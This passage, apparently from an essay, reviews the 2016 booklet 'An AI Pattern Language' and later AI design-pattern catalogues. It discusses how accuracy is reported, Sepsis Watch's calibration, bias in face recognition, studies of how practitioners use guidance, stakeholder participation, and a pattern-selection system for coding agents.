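Users and buyers also need to know how often a system is right. Pattern 11, "Explain the Conditions of Accuracy", comes from an engineer whose company's software sorted texts into 111 categories. Clients kept asking how accurate it was and thought 45% was terrible. The engineer answered that there were many categories and that some, such as fitness and dieting, were very similar.

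The engineer had a point, because picking one of 111 categories at random is right 0.9% of the time, and 45% is about 50 times better. But suppose that 40% of the texts belong to a single category. A program that always names that category is right 40% of the time, so in this invented case the engineer's system is only five percentage points better. A client could detect such a program by asking for the accuracy within each category and averaging the 111 results. The program would score 100% in one category and zero in the rest, an average of 0.9%.

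The kind of mistake matters too. If 20 of the 55 errors in every 100 texts are between related topics like fitness and dieting, the company could count these as correct and report 65%. That figure may be fair to an advertiser selling running shoes but not to a clinic for eating disorders. The engineer said the company usually came up with "proxy numbers" close to what the client believed accuracy to be. Such numbers can help a client, but they also let the seller choose the measure after seeing the results.

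A system's accuracy also depends on what information is available when it makes a prediction. A doctor at Duke told Sandhu and colleagues that ordering blood cultures, a test for infection, reliably brought a call from Sepsis Watch an hour later. The doctor had already thought of infection, so a correct prediction added little. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) raises the same concern about another model, whose predictions may reflect doctors' own suspicions in the records. A hospital should therefore ask how accurate a model's predictions are when they are made before anyone has ordered a test.

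Accuracy on a single attempt can also hide unreliability over many. If a system is right 98% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will get ten tasks in a row right only about 82% of the time. The lower figure is more relevant to someone who relies on the system many times a day.

### Admitting mistakes

"Prove Success by Showing Failure" (Pattern 12) comes from a product manager for a recommendation system. The team wanted to tell users when a suggestion seemed right, close or wrong, and to let them decide that they "absolutely don't want to eat Thai tonight". The example falls short of the title because the manager describes admitting uncertainty in advance, not publishing a record of failures.

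Admitting uncertainty helps only if the stated confidence is about right. If a system recommends 100 restaurants with 80% confidence, the user should like about 80 of them. Sepsis Watch marked patients in red when their risk score was above 60%, but only about 20% of them went on to have sepsis. Anyone who read the score as a probability would have overestimated the danger by a factor of three or more. Four false alarms for each real case may be acceptable when an alarm only leads to a phone call and the alternative is a missed case of sepsis, but they would be much less acceptable if the system started treatment by itself.

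The Duke doctors noticed failures on their own, including patients who went to intensive care without a call from Sepsis Watch. Several asked to see cases that they had missed and the system had caught. A full record would include both, since judging how useful the system is requires knowing what it catches as well as its misses and false alarms.

### Choosing the baseline

Pattern 13, "Establish a Baseline", recommends comparing a system's accuracy with human performance. The founder behind the pattern warned that the "human gold standard" is "shockingly good and shockingly bad in different cases". People are poor at guessing a stranger's age from a photograph, for example, so software can beat them and still be unreliable. The founder also asked whether the goal was to be correct or to match what a person would think. A shop that sells alcohol needs to know a customer's real age, but an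 app that tells people how old they look only has to match what other people would guess.

People's opinion of a system can depend on what they compare it with. At Duke, nurses and emergency doctors had different views of Sepsis Watch, and both may be correct. The nurses compared it with an older scoring system and overwhelmingly preferred it. The emergency doctors compared it with their own ability to spot sepsis, which they believed was already good, and thought the tool would be more useful to trainees or at smaller hospitals.

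A hospital choosing diagnostic software should compare it with what it would otherwise do, which for a very hard case often means calling in a specialist. The hospital would also want to know how well doctors diagnose with the software, since most hospitals would use it that way.

A San Francisco investor quoted in the booklet compared machines favorably with people: "Machines are not biased. They don't think all Asians look alike, you know?" In 2019, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested almost exactly this claim. They ran 189 face recognition algorithms on more than 18 million photographs and counted false positives, in which an algorithm mistakes two different people for the same person. When the algorithms compared one photograph with another, false positives were often 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces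 than for white ones, depending on the algorithm.

The investor conceded that the training data could be biased, but argued that developers can detect and correct a machine's biases more precisely than a person's. The tests support this part of the claim. Nobody could test a human border guard on millions of comparisons, and some algorithms developed in Asia showed no such gap between Asian and white faces. Because the algorithms differed so much, a buyer needs the particular product's error rates for each group of people it will be used on.

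## What the interviews left out, and what later catalogues added

According to David Weinberger's notes on Joho the Blog, Elish said in a short talk that none of the practitioners were thinking about social justice, and that "An AI Pattern Language" argues for a way to translate between that concern and others, such as accuracy. Its thirteen entries don't work through such a translation, but a simple example is a buyer asking for a face recognition product's error rates by group, which is a question about both justice and accuracy.

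### Whose errors count

Suppose a company sells software that checks the identity of people applying for a welfare benefit, and advertises 95% accuracy. Of 10,000 applicants, 9,000 belong to a majority group and 1,000 to a minority. The software makes 500 mistakes, 200 of them about minority applicants, so its error rate is six times as high for the minority (20%) as for the majority (3.3%). The company then considers two ways to improve the software.

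| Version (invented figures) | Errors, majority | Errors, minority | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 300 (3.3%) | 200 (20%) | 95.0% |
| Halve the majority's errors | 150 (1.7%) | 200 (20%) | 96.5% |
| Bring the minority's error rate down to the majority's | 300 (3.3%) | 33 (3.3%) | 96.7% |

A client who asks only for overall accuracy will see little difference between the two improved versions, although one leaves minority applicants 12 times as likely to suffer a mistake. Asking whose errors the company counted would reveal this. The type of error also matters, because wrongly rejected applicants lose money they may need for rent, while the agency bears the loss from wrongly accepted ones.

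Translating a question into this form is attractive because an engineer can act on it, but doing so leaves the system's purpose unquestioned. Yarden Katz, another speaker at the session, wanted people to ask who sets the metrics and who benefits from them. Software that reads every face equally well could still be unwelcome, as it was in the Canadian malls.

Pattern 3 covers only a firm's paying clients, and the entries don't quote anyone who is affected by a system without being a client. The closest they come is the Miami founder's account of people who loved what the company was doing but were "so scared" and thought of the film *Minority Report*. Readers have only the founder's version, followed by an explanation of why there was no need to worry.

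The questions may have contributed to the gap. Elish and Hwang write that they asked about "the social aspects of product adoption", and a founder who hears "adoption" will naturally think of customers. But Weinberger's notes describe a broader question about designers' responsibility for social implications, which left room for an answer about justice. The interviews are good evidence that the subject didn't come up unprompted, but weaker evidence that the practitioners didn't care about it.

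Interviewing practitioners is still worthwhile because they know about choices that nobody else can see. Few clients of the investment start-up would have wondered in what order the program placed their trades. Someone who wants to change such a choice also has to know what the people making it already regard as a problem. The founder cared about "ordering bias", so a critic could start from there and ask about other kinds of bias. The interviews can't supply the experience of the people affected by the systems, so a researcher would have to ask them separately.

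### Who cited the booklet

At least two later papers cite the booklet, both with an author from Data & Society. One is Elish and Boyd's *Situating Methods in the Magic of Big Data and Artificial Intelligence* (2017). They argue against "blind faith" in data-driven technologies and want to free machine learning from cycles of hype and fear. They propose thinking of machine learning as a kind of computational ethnography, so that practitioners reflect on their methods as an anthropologist would. The booklet is relevant to that argument because it records how practitioners reason, but Elish was citing her own work.

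Moss and Schüür (2018) wrote the other paper, *How Modes of Myth-Making Affect the Particulars of DS/ML Adoption in Industry*, which uses the booklet for a narrower point. It compares two stories that companies hear about machine learning. In one, machine learning is a module that a company can add to what it already does. In the other, it resembles early electricity, which was so complicated that many companies hired a vice president to deal with it.

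Moss and Schüür describe an entertainment media company that had hired consultants to advise it on using its data. Managers on the technology side told the consultants to "tread lightly" around the writers and other creative staff, who might fear for their jobs. The creative staff were sceptical but interested, and could talk calmly about automating the routine parts of their work. The resistance came from the technology side. The consultants wanted the company's two overworked data analysts to help define metrics such as "daily active user", but the client insisted that the analysts' main job was to answer requests.

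In their conclusion, Moss and Schüür quote the booklet on a user's "affective relationship to the product or system", meaning how the person feels about it. They use the phrase to explain why it is often hard to get employees to take part when a company presents machine learning as equal or superior to humans. The case also adds to Pattern 9, because the technical managers most feared losing their role as heroes, and a designer following that pattern might not think to reassure them. It is a single case, though, and Moss and Schüür are describing how a client received advice from their own side.

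Neither citation is evidence that the booklet influenced the larger pattern catalogues that came later. Their similar format isn't evidence either, because Alexander and the programmers who borrowed from him had already made it widely known. Fassbender, a researcher in Berlin who proposes patterns for transparent and auditable AI, traces the history of patterns through urban planning and software engineering. Fassbender chose patterns to give guidance on AI that is neither too high-level nor too specific.

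### Later catalogues

Google PAIR's *People + AI Guidebook* (2019, updated 2021) combines design patterns with six longer chapters, case studies and workshop materials. It draws on academic research and on insights from more than a hundred Google employees and industry experts. Its patterns offer advice, such as emphasising how an app will benefit users rather than the technology underneath, according to *Investigating How Practitioners Use Human-AI Guidelines* (Yildirim, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2023). The guidebook illustrates its patterns with three imaginary apps, including one that identifies plants, whereas Elish and Hwang's speakers talked about products they had worked on.

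The patterns in Microsoft's HAX Toolkit, a collection of resources for designing how people interact with AI, are more uniform than the booklet's. Each has a problem, a solution, a "use when" field, instructions, user benefits and common pitfalls. Several are close to patterns in the booklet but easier to apply. Pattern 12 in the booklet is about communicating that a system is fallible. In Microsoft's Pattern 2D, designers find the conditions in which the system is most likely to perform poorly and warn users about them. In Pattern 2B, they match the precision of any numbers to the system's performance, so an app that can only predict a bus's arrival to within ten minutes shouldn't give the time as 14:07.

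The Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, has separate fields for the people who apply a pattern and the people it affects. This improves on the booklet, but the fields help only if someone fills them in well. The *Human realism* entry, for user experience designers, lists employees, management and consumers as the people affected, and nobody outside the company and its market. It lists "increased level of human trust" as the benefit and "increased development effort" as the only drawback. People could also trust a system more than they should because it seems human, which is surely a more serious drawback. The single "known use" is a 2014 article with recommendations for artificial care providers, not a product in which someone tried the pattern.

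Rewriting the booklet's Pattern 2, "Open Up the Black Box", with fields like these makes its gaps easy to see:

| Field | Pattern 2, rewritten | In the 2016 entry? |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | An assistant works out private facts, such as a home address, and alarms people by using them without asking. | Yes |
| Solution | Show users all the inferences in one place, where they can adjust, turn off or delete them. | Yes |
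| Use when | Users can judge whether an inference is right, and deleting it doesn't endanger anyone else. (A fraudster shouldn't be able to edit a fraud detector.) | No |
| Drawbacks | Some inferences disturb people when they see them written down. The list may be incomplete. It may also reveal things about family members, who have no access to it. | Only the first |
| Known uses | Cortana's notebook | Yes, but with no figures on how many people used it or what they changed |

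The missing "use when" field matters most, because without it a designer can't tell from the entry whether a notebook would suit a different product. However, the quotations preserve details that the table loses. Cortana's designer wanted the relationship with the user to become "more indispensable", so openness was partly a way to keep people using the product. A catalogue would probably list this as "increased trust" under benefits. The designer was also surprised by how many people wanted to adjust things, which suggests testing early how much control users want in a similar feature.

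### How practitioners use guidance

Yildirim and colleagues interviewed 31 people who had used Google's guidebook, from 23 product teams at 14 organisations. Sixteen worked at Google. Most of the 31 were designers and product managers, and the researchers didn't manage to recruit any engineers or data scientists. Each interview lasted 30 to 60 minutes, and the researchers asked people to describe a recent case in which they had used the guidance.

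People often described using the guidebook to educate themselves and their colleagues, write internal guidelines, reach agreement with other teams and win support for their approach, though the researchers had mainly expected to hear about product design. Managers treated it more as a strategic resource, while individual designers used it for specific tasks. Users missed having help at the start of a project with choosing a problem that AI should solve.

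These findings support the idea that a shared vocabulary is useful, and Elish and Hwang hoped their own patterns would provide one. They don't show that the guidebook made any product better, and the study wasn't designed to test that. Everyone in the sample had experience with the guidebook, so the study can't show how many practitioners had never heard of it. Two of the researchers had also helped to develop the guidelines, although they didn't conduct the interviews. The study is now partly a historical record of teams that worked on applications such as recommendations, fraud detection and text prediction.

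The time it takes to learn to use patterns may be another obstacle. Corneli, Danoff and other members of a peer learning project ran conference workshops on working with patterns, and concluded that 60 to 90 minutes was too short for people to absorb the methods. They had more success in semester-long courses. A product team that reads a catalogue between meetings may well get less out of it than its publishers expect.

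More recent evidence covers the people Elish and Hwang's interviews left out. In *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) compared what guidance recommends with what companies do. They analysed 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, none of them private companies. Of these organisations, 26 recommended involving stakeholders to share decision-making power, for example by giving affected communities a voice. The researchers then surveyed 130 AI practitioners, who answered most questions about one particular system, and interviewed ten of them.

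The practitioners' reasons were mainly commercial. When they involved people from outside, 58% wanted to understand their needs and 48% wanted to make the product easier to use, while only 11% wanted to give agency to the people it affected. The groups they involved fit the same picture:

| Group | Said their system affects this group | Involved this group |
|---|---|---|
| People affected who are not users | 32% | 11% |
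| The general public | 28% | 4% |

Even if every team that involved affected non-users had expected to affect them, about two-thirds of the teams that expected such effects did not involve those people. At least six in seven of the teams that expected to affect the general public did not involve it. Kallina and colleagues also found no significant difference between how often teams involved groups they expected to affect and how often they involved groups they didn't. With 130 respondents, they could have missed a modest difference, but probably not a strong one.

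Eight of the ten interviewees also said that most outside involvement came late, once there was something to show, and none had worked with users or the people affected to decide a system's objective. One interviewee had identified serious risks to a vulnerable group and found that management cared only about the company's reputation: "when it's bad press and it's gonna affect our numbers, we'll do a bit."

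The researchers recruited survey participants through their own online networks and a paid research platform, so the percentages may not hold for the whole industry. The interviewees were unusually interested in involving stakeholders, which if anything makes their complaints more worrying. The survey came nine years after the booklet and had a larger sample, and its results fit Elish's remark about social justice well. It also strengthens the case for interviewing practitioners, because 44% of respondents said the developer team helped decide whom to involve.

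Inviting more people isn't enough. Chelsea Barabas, who moderated the session where Elish spoke, had worked on joint design projects that backfired, some because the organisers collected a lot of data and gave too little back. A catalogue could usefully record what the affected people were able to change, as well as who they were.

### Patterns for AI agents

AI agents can now read patterns too. *Patterns for a New Generation* (Corneli, Danoff and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental system built around two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Each pattern has a context, a tension ("if" and "however"), a suggested action, a reason, optional evidence and next steps for testing the pattern. While working, the agent picks a pattern that fits the user's intention and records why. Afterwards it records what happened and how that should affect future use.

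The system starts with more confidence in some patterns than in others:

| Evidence listed? | Next steps listed? | Starting confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0.9 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.8 |
| No | Yes | 0.4 |
| No | No | 0.2 |

It then gives each candidate a score, G, where lower is better, and chooses at random with probabilities proportional to e^(−G/τ). Raising τ makes it more likely to choose a pattern with a worse score. If two patterns score 0.1 and 0.3, the better one has a 73% chance of being chosen when τ is 0.2 and a 98% chance when τ is 0.05. The agent therefore usually follows the pattern that looks best but sometimes tries another, which lets it gather evidence about newer patterns.

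Corneli and colleagues set a stricter standard for patterns than Elish and Hwang did. A candidate has to survive repeated rounds of use and review, in which people or agents record how it fails and revise it. By that standard, the booklet's thirteen entries are only candidates. But their system bases a pattern's starting confidence on whether its evidence field is filled in, so a worthless sentence there could raise the confidence from 0.4 to 0.8. The system also checks an agent's records only against the log of the same session. Checking them against test results or the code the agent changed is still future work.
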